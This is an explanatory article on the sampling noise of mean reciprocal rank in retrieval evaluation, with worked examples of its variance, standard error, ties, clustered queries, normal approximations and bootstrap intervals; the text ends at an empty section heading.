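# Sampling noise in mean reciprocal rank, and how many test queries are needed to tell two models apart

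## What is mean reciprocal rank, and why does it depend on which queries were drawn?

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is a score for systems that respond to a query with a ranked list, such as search engines, question-answering programs and the retrieval models that look up documents for a language model. It is an average over a set of test queries and depends only on how far down each list the first correct answer appears. Researchers often use MRR to decide which of two models is better. But the test queries are usually a sample, and a different sample would have given both models different scores. When two models are close in quality, the choice of sample alone can give the worse one a higher score.

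### The measure

A query, in what follows, is one test case for which a model returns a ranked list; the information-retrieval literature often calls it a "topic". The reciprocal rank (RR) of a query is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third. If no correct answer appears, the reciprocal rank is 0. For n queries whose first correct answers stand at positions r₁ to rₙ,

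MRR = (1/n) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ).

Suppose a model receives three queries and its first correct answers are at positions 1, 4 and 20. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25 and 0.05, so the MRR is 1.30/3, or 0.433.

Most evaluations consider only the results down to some position k, the cut-off, and treat anything lower as a miss. The resulting score is written MRR@k. With a cut-off of 10, the third query in the example scores 0, and MRR@10 is 1.25/3, or 0.417. With a cut-off of 3, only the first query scores above 0, and MRR@3 is 0.333. A cut-off at k lowers any query's score by at most 1/(k+1), so MRR@10 is never more than 1/11 (about 0.09) below the MRR of the full list. MRR@1 is the share of queries with a correct answer on top.

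A query's score changes much more with rank near the top of the list than further down. Moving the first correct answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to the score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 0.011. Any correct answers lower in the list don't affect the score.

The reciprocal of an MRR is the harmonic mean of the positions, though people sometimes read it as the average position. In the example above, the harmonic mean is 1/0.433, or 2.3, while the average position is 8.3. Kenneth Litkowski, whose abstract appears in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), interpreted a score of 0.281 as a correct answer in fourth place on average. But a system that puts the right answer first for 28.1% of the questions and finds nothing for the rest also gets 0.281.

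### Where it came from and who uses it

MRR became well known through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event at which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scores competing systems on common test sets. TREC-8, the eighth conference, added a question-answering track in 1999. Each system received 200 short factual questions and returned up to five text snippets for each, of at most 50 or 250 bytes (NIST, *Question Answering Track*). The scoring rule, given in NIST's *Question Answering Collections*, is the one above. Each question scores the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct response, or 0 if none is correct, and these scores are averaged over all questions. With five responses, a question can score only 0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. NIST's slide *Reciprocal Rank* lists these "6 possible values" among the measure's properties, and also that a system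 gets no credit for recognising that it does not know the answer.

The measure is a few years older than that track. It is used for known-item search, which Kantor and Voorhees define in *The TREC-5 Confusion Track* as finding a single target document in a large collection. Their 1996 track set 49 such tasks on badly scanned text, and NIST's *TREC-5 "Confusion" Track* gives the mean reciprocal rank of the target as the score. Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees, in *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track*, write as if they had devised MRR for their own 1997 track on searching recorded news, so the NIST accounts do not quite agree. They wanted it because they expected poor results and wished to give partial credit for targets found at lower ranks. The systems then did so well that the organisers switched to the percentage of targets found in first place. The best system reached 78.7% with human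 transcripts and 76.6% when it had to recognise the speech itself, a difference of one topic out of 47.

MRR still applies most naturally to searches with one known answer. In a task of the 2025 CheckThat! competition, entrants had to find the scientific paper behind an implicit claim on social media. Each post had one right document, and the official measure was MRR@5 (*AIRwaves at CheckThat! 2025*, 2025). *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) applies MRR@10 to a search for biology articles. Developers also use MRR for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retrieval model fetches documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Outside document search, researchers use MRR for link prediction in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". They hide the first or last item of a true triple,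 have a model rank every candidate for the gap, and average the right candidate's reciprocal rank across triples.

Only some test sets have grown much since the 1990s. *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling* (2021) reports results on 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search queries, and on two TREC sets of 43 and 53 queries.

### Measured MRR and true MRR

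The MRR measured on a test set estimates the true MRR (μ), which is the mean reciprocal rank over the whole population of queries from which the set was drawn. Voorhees made the sampling assumption explicit in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), which treats the test questions as a random sample from a universe of possible questions. Any one set may therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about two systems. Using more questions makes this error less likely, but resources limit how many an evaluation can include.

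The true MRR depends on whether the population is all searches or all distinct queries. Suppose users type one popular query 900 times, and a model gives it a reciprocal rank of 1. They also type 100 rare queries once each, and the model scores 0.2 on each. The true MRR is 0.92 over all 1,000 searches and 0.21 over the 101 distinct queries. A test set drawn from a list of distinct queries estimates the second figure. For a comparison of Google and Bing, *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines* (2014) describes a sampling method that takes frequency into account by sorting a log of German search queries by popularity, dividing it into ten segments of equal total volume, and sampling from each.

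Organisers also change the population of queries when they clean up a test set. For the 2002 question-answering track, according to Voorhees, NIST took questions from the logs of two search engines, corrected the spelling, dropped requests for definitions, and kept mostly questions that had an answer in the document collection. A score on the resulting 500 questions measures performance on cleaned-up factual questions that newspapers can mostly answer, which are rather different from what people type into a search box.

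A model's true MRR depends on which group of users the queries come from. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrieval models on patients' questions, using MRR without a cut-off. For each question, the models searched 112,165 doctors' replies for the one that answered it. Every model scored lower on questions that a classifier marked as African American Language than on those in White Mainstream English, by 0.034 to 0.091, with roughly 650 questions in each group. For one of the six models, the gap could be due to chance. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, since the two groups of patients asked about different things. When the researchers rewrote mainstream questions with features of African American Language, the gap was 0.023 to 0.051. A larger sample of queries from one group therefore does not provide an estimate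 of a model's MRR for the other.

"Model A is better than model B" is usually a claim about a population of queries. Someone choosing a search model for a website, for example, cares much more about next month's queries than about the 500 on file. But if a help desk has a complete, fixed list of 300 standard questions and both models have been tested on all of them, there is no query-sampling noise, and the measured MRR is the true MRR. A lead of 0.001 on that list is real, though it may be too small to be worth paying for.

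The same distinction now appears in the testing of language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) provides a statistical framework for such tests. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because it has to allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. These results concern the share of correct answers, which behaves exactly like MRR@1.

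Query sampling is one source of error among several. Labels may be missing. In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, the correct answers come from citations, so a relevant article that the citing author left out counts as wrong. Assessors may also disagree about labels. When three assessors judged each response in the 2002 track, Voorhees found some disagreement on 1,886 of 15,948 responses. Training also involves chance. In *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling*, two related ranking scores varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of less than one point, even on the small TREC sets. A language model may also answer the same question differently when asked again, and the method in NIST's *New Report* separates this variation from differences between questions. A larger test set does not correct a systematic labelling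 error or show how another training run would have turned out.

### Ten queries, drawn twice

A small invented population shows how mean reciprocal rank depends on which queries are drawn. It contains four kinds of query, which two models handle as follows.

| Share of the population | Reciprocal rank of A | Reciprocal rank of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

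Model A's true MRR is 0.80 and model B's is 0.75, so A is better by 0.05. If we draw ten queries that match the population exactly (four of the first kind, three of the second, two of the third and one of the fourth), the measured scores are also 0.80 and 0.75. If a second draw has four, two, three and one, only one query has changed kind, but A now scores 0.75 and B scores 0.80. Over many random draws of ten from this population, B scores higher about 25% of the time, the two tie about 16% of the time, and A scores higher the remaining 59%.

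Variance measures how widely values scatter and is the average squared distance from the mean. In the same population, model A's reciprocal rank lies 0.2 above its mean on 70% of queries, 0.3 below it on 20% and 0.8 below it on 10%, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.11. The standard deviation (σ) is the square root of the variance, here 0.33, and is on the same scale as the reciprocal ranks.

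Both terms describe single queries. To describe a whole test, imagine repeatedly drawing ten queries and recording A's MRR each time. The standard deviation of those MRRs is the standard error. For independent queries it equals σ/√n, which here is 0.33/√10, or about 0.105. The true gap between the models is less than half this standard error.

Correlation (ρ) measures how closely two models' reciprocal ranks rise and fall together across queries, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Models A and B both put the answer first on the same 40% of queries and both fail on the same 10%, and their correlation is 0.45. Real models also often succeed and fail on the same queries.

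Averages of many independent values tend to follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape completely determined by its mean and standard deviation. About 95% of its area lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With 100 queries, model A's standard error is 0.033, so about 95 of every 100 such test sets would give it a measured MRR between 0.735 and 0.865. The distribution function Φ(z) is the share of the area to the left of a point z standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. Model B's true MRR of 0.75 is 1.51 standard errors below A's, and Φ(−1.51) is 0.066, so A would measure below 0.75 on roughly 7% of test sets with 100 queries. The chance of ranking the two models in the wrong order is different, because B's measured score also varies from one test set to the next.

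## How much does one model's MRR vary from one query set to another?

For the good models in the examples below, the standard deviation of the reciprocal rank (σ) is about 0.4. With 1,000 test queries, the standard error of the MRR (σ/√n) is therefore about 0.013.

### From single queries to the average

Let R be the position of the first correct answer for a randomly drawn query, and count 1/R as 0 if the model finds no correct answer. Writing E[·] for the mean over the whole population of queries, the true MRR is μ = E[1/R]. The variance of a single reciprocal rank is then

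σ² = E[(1/R − μ)²] = E[1/R²] − 2μE[1/R] + μ² = E[1/R²] − μ².

Now draw n queries independently. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the n reciprocal ranks add up to a total with variance nσ². The MRR is this total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². Therefore

Var(MRR) = nσ²/n² = (E[1/R²] − μ²)/n.

The standard error is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many queries. This holds for any distribution of ranks, including very lopsided ones.

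The true σ is unknown, but we can estimate it from the test set by subtracting the measured MRR from each query's reciprocal rank, squaring the differences, adding them up, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root. We divide by n − 1 rather than n because the sampled scores lie slightly closer to their own average than to μ. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports σ/√n for the MRR of each ranking method it tests. Many papers report only the MRR, which isn't enough to calculate σ but does limit how large it can be.

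### The largest possible variance

A reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the number itself. It follows that E[1/R²] ≤ μ, and

σ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

The two sides are equal only if every score equals its own square, so every score must be 0 or 1. A model reaches the ceiling if, for every query, it either ranks a correct answer first or returns no correct answer. MRR@1 always reaches the ceiling because it counts only the first result.

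The ceiling on σ is highest at μ = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. No model's standard error can therefore exceed 0.5/√n if the queries are independent. For an MRR of 0.35 on 6,980 queries, the standard error is at most √(0.35 × 0.65/6,980), or 0.0057.

The variance σ² falls below its ceiling of μ(1 − μ) when a model finds some answers without ranking them first. The gap is the average of (1/R)(1 − 1/R) over all queries. This quantity is 0 for a first place or a miss, 0.25 for a second place, 0.22 for a third and 0.09 for a tenth. A model that often ranks the answer second or third therefore has an MRR that varies less from one query set to another than a model with the same average that always ranks the answer first or misses it. For example, a model that ranks every answer second has an MRR of 0.5 and a σ of 0, while a model that ranks half its answers first and misses the rest has the same MRR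 but a σ of 0.5.

Much closer limits are available if a paper also gives the share of queries with a correct answer in first place, here called h. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, note that research on knowledge graphs relies almost entirely on three measures: MRR, the mean rank, and "hits at k", the share of correct answers in the top k. Hits at 1 is h. On all other queries the reciprocal rank is at most 1/2, so its square is at most half of it. This gives an upper limit:

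σ² ≤ (h + μ)/2 − μ².

The variance is smallest if all those other queries have the same score, which gives a lower limit:

σ² ≥ h + (μ − h)²/(1 − h) − μ².

### One model in full

Suppose a model puts the first correct answer in first place for 40% of queries, second for 20%, third for 10% and fifth for 10%, and returns no correct answer for the remaining 20%.

| Position of the answer | Share of queries | Reciprocal rank | Squared distance from μ | Part of the variance |
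|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.200 | 50.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.333 | 0.048 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.125 | 7.9% |
| Missed | 20% | 0 | 0.306 | 38.5% |

The true MRR is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.033 + 0.02 = 0.553. The mean squared reciprocal rank is 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.011 + 0.004 = 0.465, so the variance is 0.465 − 0.553² = 0.159 and σ is 0.399. At this MRR, σ can be at most 0.497. With h = 0.4, the tighter limits on σ are 0.365 and 0.413.

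The standard error is 0.056 with 50 queries, the number of topics in each of the early TREC evaluations, according to *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021). It falls to 0.028 with 200 queries, as in the first TREC question-answering track, and to 0.013 with 1,000. The public leaderboard for MS MARCO documents has 5,793 queries, which would give this model a standard error of 0.005.

These figures measure how far a score tends to fall from the true MRR. When a model is scored on two separate query sets of equal size, both scores vary, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times the standard error, or 0.080 with 50 queries and 0.007 with 5,793. The same model could easily score 0.51 on one set of 50 queries and 0.59 on another.

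First places and misses make up 60% of this model's queries and contribute 89% of its variance. Second places contribute almost nothing, because their score of 0.5 is close to the mean. For a model with an MRR of 0.2, each second place would be 0.3 above the mean and would contribute much more. For any model, misses and answers in fourth place or lower all score between 0 and 0.25, so the spread depends mainly on how many answers reach the first two or three places and how many fall far short of them. Whether an answer is eighth or eightieth makes little difference. If this model put its fifth-place answers in tenth place, σ would rise only from 0.399 to 0.409.

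Ganguly (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, arrives at the same pattern from a different question: how much does a query's score change if a program reshuffles the results at random? In the simplest case, the list contains one relevant document, which moves to any other position with equal probability. For a list of 100 documents, the reciprocal rank changes by 0.96 on average if the document started in first place, by 0.46 if it started second and by 0.09 if it started tenth. (These values come from the sum in Ganguly's derivation. The simplified formula printed after it has lost a term of 1/k, where k is the starting position, and gives 0.95 for first place.)

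The invented model is fairly realistic. Mustru, a small question-answering project, lists its program's results on 198 TREC-8 questions on its website. The program ranked the correct answer first for 97 questions, second for 25, third for 5, fourth for 9 and fifth for 7, and missed the other 55. These counts give an MRR of 0.580, a σ of 0.438 and a standard error of 0.031. The σ is somewhat higher than in the example because a larger share of the questions ended in a first place or a miss.

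### A model that ranks at random

A model that orders N candidates at random is a useful baseline, and its mean and variance have exact formulas. If there is one correct answer, it is equally likely to land in any of the N positions. The mean reciprocal rank is therefore H_N/N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and the variance for one query is

σ² = (1/N)(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/N²) − (H_N/N)².

The *InverseHarmonicMeanRank* documentation page for PyKEEN, a software library for knowledge-graph models, gives the same formulas. For 1,000 candidates, the mean is 0.0075 and σ is 0.040. σ is more than five times the mean because nearly all queries score close to 0 and about one in a thousand scores 1.

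Hoyt and colleagues use this baseline to compare scores between datasets of different sizes. A random model has an average MRR of 0.23 on Nations, their smallest dataset, which has 14 candidate entities, and 0.0003 on WN18-RR, their largest, which has 40,559. One of their proposed measures subtracts the random mean from a model's MRR and divides the difference by the standard error of a random model, which gives the number of standard errors the model is above chance. By this measure, the results on the two smaller datasets were less significant than those on the two larger ones, even though the raw MRRs were higher on the smaller datasets.

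The paper's appendix approximates the mean and variance of the reciprocal rank under random ranking by letting the rank be any real number between 1 and N. This gives a mean of ln N/(N − 1) and a variance of 1/N − (ln N/(N − 1))². Both are too low at N = 1,000.

| 1,000 candidates, one query | Mean | Variance | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00749 | 0.00159 | 0.0398 |
| Continuous approximation | 0.00691 | 0.00095 | 0.0309 |
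| Variance formula as printed | 0.00691 | −0.00591 | none |

The continuous approximation understates the mean by 8% and the variance by 40%. A real ranking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a first place, which scores 1. The approximation spreads roughly that chance over all values between 1 and 2, which score between 1 and 0.5. The variance is understated more than the mean because it depends on the squared scores, and squaring makes the loss larger.

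The last row of the table comes from a misprint. Hoyt and colleagues first give the general variance formula correctly, but they drop the square from the second term when they insert the limits 1 and N. The printed expression, 1/N − ln N/(N − 1), is negative for every N above 1, which is impossible for a variance. Their next formula, for the variance of the MRR, repeats the error and also divides the sum of the single-query variances by n instead of n², so the result doesn't shrink as queries are added. The paper's case study can't have used these formulas, since its scores require the square root of the variance. The documentation for PyKEEN, the library in which Hoyt and colleagues implemented their measures, gives the exact sum with the correct n².

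The random baseline helps to decide whether a model is better than chance, but it underestimates the noise in a good model's score. On 200 queries with 1,000 candidates each, the standard error is 0.0028 for the random model and ten times as large for the model with an MRR of 0.553.

### What a cut-off does to the variance

A cut-off at position k lowers the mean reciprocal rank and, for a random model, the variance as well. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff K Under Random Rankings*, derive the exact mean and variance of average precision, a measure that takes all relevant results into account. With only one relevant result, average precision is the same as reciprocal rank, as NIST points out, and the formulas reduce to a mean of H_k/N and a variance of (1/N)(1 + 1/2² + … + 1/k²) − (H_k/N)². With 1,000 candidates and a cut-off of 10, the mean falls from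 0.0075 to 0.0029, but σ only falls from 0.0398 to 0.0393, because the top ten positions produce almost all of the variance.

For a reasonably good model, a cut-off at rank k raises the variance slightly. Suppose the cut-off lowers the true MRR from μ to μ − τ. Each score it sets to zero was at most 1/(k + 1), so the mean squared score falls by at most τ/(k + 1). The squared mean falls by μ² − (μ − τ)² = τ(2μ − τ). The variance is the mean squared score minus the squared mean, so it rises if 2μ − τ is greater than 1/(k + 1). This holds whenever the true MRR@k is above 1/(2k + 2), which is about 0.045 for a cut-off of 10. Most published models are well above that.

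The cut-off has little effect on σ at the usual values. The MS MARCO leaderboards that Craswell and colleagues describe, for example, use 10 for passages and 100 for whole documents. Suppose that half of the misses in the worked example are answers in 20th place that a cut-off of 10 excludes. Without the cut-off, σ would be 0.392 instead of 0.399. Stricter cut-offs affect the same model more, and σ rises to 0.420 for MRR@3 and 0.490 for MRR@1.

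### Tied scores

So far, each query has had a definite rank. But a model may give several candidates exactly the same score, and the evaluation program then has to decide their order. Suppose g candidates score higher than the correct answer and t others tie with it. If the program breaks the tie at random, the correct answer is equally likely to take any position from g + 1 to g + t + 1. Its expected reciprocal rank is

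(H_{g+t+1} − H_g)/(t + 1), with H₀ = 0.

*Learning the Past from the Future* (Amarnath, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to score simple ranking rules that often produce ties. With a cut-off at k, positions after k contribute 0 to the average.

If the correct answer ties with three others at the top of the list, its expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.521. Breaking the tie at random gives 1, 0.5, 0.333 or 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Using the expected score and breaking ties at random give the same mean over many tests, but random tie-breaking adds to the variance between queries. If all 1,000 queries in a test had this four-way tie, random tie-breaking alone would give the MRR a standard error of 0.009, which using the expected score would eliminate.

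When the correct answer is tied, the reciprocal of its average rank is always lower than its expected reciprocal rank. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) defines the "realistic" rank as the mean of the optimistic rank, which puts the correct answer first among its ties, and the pessimistic rank, which puts it last. In the four-way tie, the realistic rank is 2.5. Its reciprocal is 0.4, while the expected reciprocal rank is 0.521.

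The order of the data can distort a score far more than random tie-breaking does. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines recommendation tests in which each row lists the correct item first, followed by 30 wrong ones. Some sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, so the correct item wins every tie. If a useless model gives all 31 items the same score, its reciprocal rank is 1 on every query, with no variance, while the expected value under random tie-breaking is 0.13. On 30,000 rows of Amazon data, one simple scoring rule reached 0.85 on NDCG@10, another measure that rewards high positions. When Guo and colleagues broke ties by a scrambled code based on the user and item, the score fell to 0.17. Over 100 scramblings, the standard deviation was only 0.0012. On 200 rows, similar ties would produce a standard deviation of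 about 0.015. Adding rows reduces this random variation but not the error from the original order.

Modern neural models also produce ties. Developers often run them with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time, and the lower precision can round different scores to the same value. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 717 English queries with 100 candidates each. With 32-bit numbers, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B had an MRR@10 of 0.775. With a 16-bit format, the usual evaluation gave 0.785, but the expected score over all tie orders was 0.694. The best and worst possible orders differed by 0.38 on average. That range is much wider than the noise from random tie-breaking, because its endpoints require every tie in the test set to go the same way.

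The usual evaluation overstated the 16-bit scores of all five models, though by less than 0.01 for three of them. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened because the correct items tended to come early in the data. Their remedy is to calculate only the final scores with 32-bit numbers, which takes very little extra computation. For Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, this brought the expected MRR@10 back to 0.772 and reduced the range to 0.012.

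### Queries that come in groups

The formula σ²/n requires independent queries. Many test sets contain several queries from the same user, or several questions about the same document or subject. A model that handles a document badly will probably fail on more than one question about it, so ten questions about one document provide less information than ten about different documents.

Suppose the n queries come in groups of m, and the scores of two queries in the same group have correlation r. Each query has m − 1 partners in its group, and each pair adds a covariance of rσ² to the variance of the total. The variance of the total is then nσ² + n(m − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives

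Var(MRR) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 queries, ten from each of 100 users, with a within-user correlation of 0.2. The inflation factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. For the model with σ = 0.399, the standard error rises from 0.013 to 0.021, the same as for 357 independent queries. Large groups can increase the standard error substantially even if the correlation is weak. With 50 questions on each of 20 documents and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the 1,000 questions give the same standard error as about 290 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, the effective sample size is the number of groups.

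If the groups are the same size, the standard error can be calculated without knowing r. It is the standard deviation of the groups' MRRs divided by the square root of the number of groups. In the example with 100 users, the group MRRs would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, which again gives a standard error of 0.021.

Ranks from knowledge graph tests come in groups. As Hoyt and colleagues describe, the standard procedure uses each true triple twice, once to predict its first item and once to predict its last, so a test set of 5,000 triples produces 10,000 ranks in pairs. If the correlation within pairs were 0.3, the standard error would be 14% higher than the formula for 10,000 independent ranks gives. Some entities also occur in many triples, which creates larger, more uneven groups.

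For uneven groups, the bootstrap can estimate sampling noise by redrawing from the test set with replacement and recomputing the score each time, but it has to redraw whole groups. Amarnath tested models that reconstruct missing records of online activity, using 484 ranked lists from 384 Wikipedia users and 3,000 lists from 2,686 Reddit users. The bootstrap redrew users 2,000 times, including all of each selected user's lists. The Wikipedia data had only 1.26 lists per user, so the correction is probably modest. With equal groups of that size and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise by about 6%. All of the lists came from three two-hour periods per dataset, and Amarnath notes that the resulting intervals cover variation between users within those periods but not variation between periods.

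Groups increase the noise when they are themselves a sample, as when 100 users represent all users. If the groups are fixed categories that cover the whole population, and the test set draws from each in its correct proportion, the differences between categories add no noise, so the standard error is smaller than σ/√n. The sample of German search queries described earlier, with equal numbers from ten bands of popularity, can have this smaller standard error if models do better on popular queries than on rare ones.

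## When is the normal curve a good approximation, and what can replace it?

The normal curve usually describes the noise in a measured MRR well when there are at least 50 independent queries and the true MRR is between about 0.3 and 0.7. When the true MRR is near 0 or 1, the curve can be badly wrong even with several hundred queries, because the scores cluster at one end of the scale.

### How large the error can be

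The central limit theorem is the reason for using the normal curve at all. If the queries are independent and σ is above 0, then for every number x,

P((MRR − μ)/(σ/√n) ≤ x) → Φ(x) as n grows.

The central limit theorem applies to any distribution of ranks, because reciprocal ranks lie between 0 and 1 and so have finite variance. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the normal approximation's error for a particular number of queries n.

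The Berry–Esseen theorem does. Let β be the mean of |1/R − μ|³ divided by σ³. The two sides above then differ by at most Cβ/√n, where the constant C is the same for every distribution. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry-Esseen type inequalities*, proved that C can be 0.4748, and also proved two sharper limits:

error ≤ 0.33554(β + 0.415)/√n and error ≤ 0.3328(β + 0.429)/√n.

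*The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) uses 0.4690 as a constant that works for every n. No constant below 0.4097 can work. The paper proves that 0.4097 itself is enough once n passes about 2·exp(10¹⁷), which no test set will reach.

For the model with an MRR of 0.553 in the previous section, β is 1.18. Shevtsova's first limit gives a maximum error of 0.076 with 50 queries and 0.017 with 1,000. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 2,900 queries. These limits cover the worst possible distribution, so they are very pessimistic for this model. The normal curve's actual error depends mainly on how skewed the model's scores are.

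### Skewness and a correction for it

Skewness (γ) measures lopsidedness. It is the mean cubed distance from μ, with its sign, divided by σ³. A long tail of low scores makes it negative. Over independent queries, the third central moments add up just as variances do, so the sum of n scores has a third central moment of nγσ³ and a standard deviation of σ√n. The skewness of the sum, and therefore of the MRR, is

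nγσ³/(σ√n)³ = γ/√n.

The reciprocal ranks of the model with an MRR of 0.553 have a skewness of only −0.06, because its many first places balance its many misses. For an average over 50 queries, the skewness shrinks to −0.008.

A much better model might rank the answer first for 96% of queries, second for 2%, and miss the other 2%. Its true MRR is 0.97, σ is 0.155 and γ is −5.43. With 50 queries, the standard error is 0.022 and the MRR still has a skewness of −0.77.

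The one-term Edgeworth expansion adjusts the normal curve for skewness:

P(MRR ≤ m) ≈ Φ(x) − (γ/(6√n))(x² − 1)φ(x), with x = (m − μ)/(σ/√n).

Here φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve. When n is 50, this model's MRR can only move in steps of 0.01, but the curve is smooth, so m should be halfway between two possible scores. For the chance of an MRR of 0.91 or less, we set m = 0.915, which gives x = −2.505. The normal curve gives Φ(x) = 0.0061, and the correction adds 0.0117, for a total of 0.0178. Summing over every combination of first places, second places and misses gives the exact probability, 0.0170.

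| Measured MRR, 50 queries | Exact | Normal | With skewness correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 13.0% | 12.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.98 or more | 47.0% | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| 0.94 or less | 13.3% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| 0.91 or less | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The correction helps most in the lower tail, where the plain normal curve understates the probability by almost two thirds, but it makes the estimate for a perfect score slightly worse.

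Without the half-step adjustment, the normal curve gives 32.4% for an MRR of 0.98 or more. The error of 0.145 is the largest for this model, and Shevtsova's second limit is 0.276. A formula in He and Cheng's proof comes much closer. For large n, it limits the largest error to about 0.0665(3s + |γ|)/√n, where s is the step, in units of σ, between possible single-query scores. The formula gives 0.142 for this model and 0.003 for the one with an MRR of 0.553.

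### What goes wrong near 0 and 1

The usual 95% interval is the measured MRR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a test of the 0.97 model matches its true shares exactly, this interval runs from 0.927 to 1.013, although no MRR can exceed 1. On 13% of test sets (0.96⁵⁰), all 50 answers are in first place. The measured MRR is then 1 and the estimated σ is 0, so the interval contains only the value 1 and misses the true MRR of 0.97.

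An interval's coverage is the share of test sets on which it contains the true value. For this model, the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of only 73%. It fails on the perfect test sets and also on the 13.5% of sets with 49 first places and one second place, where its lower end is 0.9704, just above the true value. Replacing 1.96 with 2.01, the value from Student's t distribution for 50 queries, moves that lower end to 0.9699, just below the true value, and raises the coverage to 87%. Coverage can jump like this because only a few different scores are likely.

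A very weak model has the same problem at the other end of the scale. If it ranks 2% of answers first and 2% second and misses the rest, its scores mirror the ones above. The interval around its MRR of 0.03 runs from −0.013 to 0.073, and the model scores 0 on 13% of test sets. The problem is worse for a model that orders 1,000 candidates at random, whose MRR@10 is 0 on 61% of test sets with 50 queries.

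### Exact distributions and the bootstrap

If we know how often a model ranks the answer in each position, we can calculate the distribution of its MRR exactly. With a cut-off of 10, every reciprocal rank is a multiple of 1/2,520, because 2,520 is the smallest number divisible by every integer from 1 to 10.

1. Make a list of 2,521 cells, one for each multiple from 0 to 1, and enter the probability of each score.
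2. Combine the list with itself. For each possible total, multiply the probabilities of every pair of scores that adds up to it, and sum the products. This operation is called convolution, and it gives the distribution for two queries.
3. Repeat until the list covers n queries, then divide the totals by n.

For the 0.97 model, two queries give a total of 2 with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, a total of 1.5 with probability 2 × 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0384, and so on. Repeated doubling gives the distribution for 50 queries in seven convolutions, five to reach 32 queries and two to combine the results for 32, 16 and 2. With a cut-off of 100, the common denominator of the reciprocal ranks has more than 40 digits, but rounding each score to the nearest 0.0001 changes the MRR by at most 0.00005.

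In practice we only know the shares in the test set, so the bootstrap uses these in place of the true ones. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes evaluation software, sets out the percentile form, in which the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of, say, 1,000 redrawn scores. With unlimited redraws, this is the same as convolving the observed shares. More redraws reduce the bootstrap's randomness, but they can't add an outcome that the test set doesn't contain. For example, if all 50 answers in the test set are in first place, every redraw will also have all its answers in first place.

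The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) uses different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The first, z₀, is the normal value Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of redrawn scores below the original score. The second, a, measures the effect of skewness, and for an average it is γ/(6√n), with γ estimated from the test set. The lower percentile moves from 2.5% to

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

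and the upper one uses +1.96 in both places.

Suppose a test set has 48 first places, one second place and one miss. The percentile interval is 0.92 to 1.00. For BCa, a is −0.128, but 16% of the redrawn scores exactly equal the original, and z₀ depends on how the program counts these ties. Counting half of them as below the original gives an interval of 0.89 to 1.00, while counting none gives 0.86 to 0.99. When the queries have many different scores, exact ties are rare and this choice hardly matters.

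### Smooth curves that stay between 0 and 1

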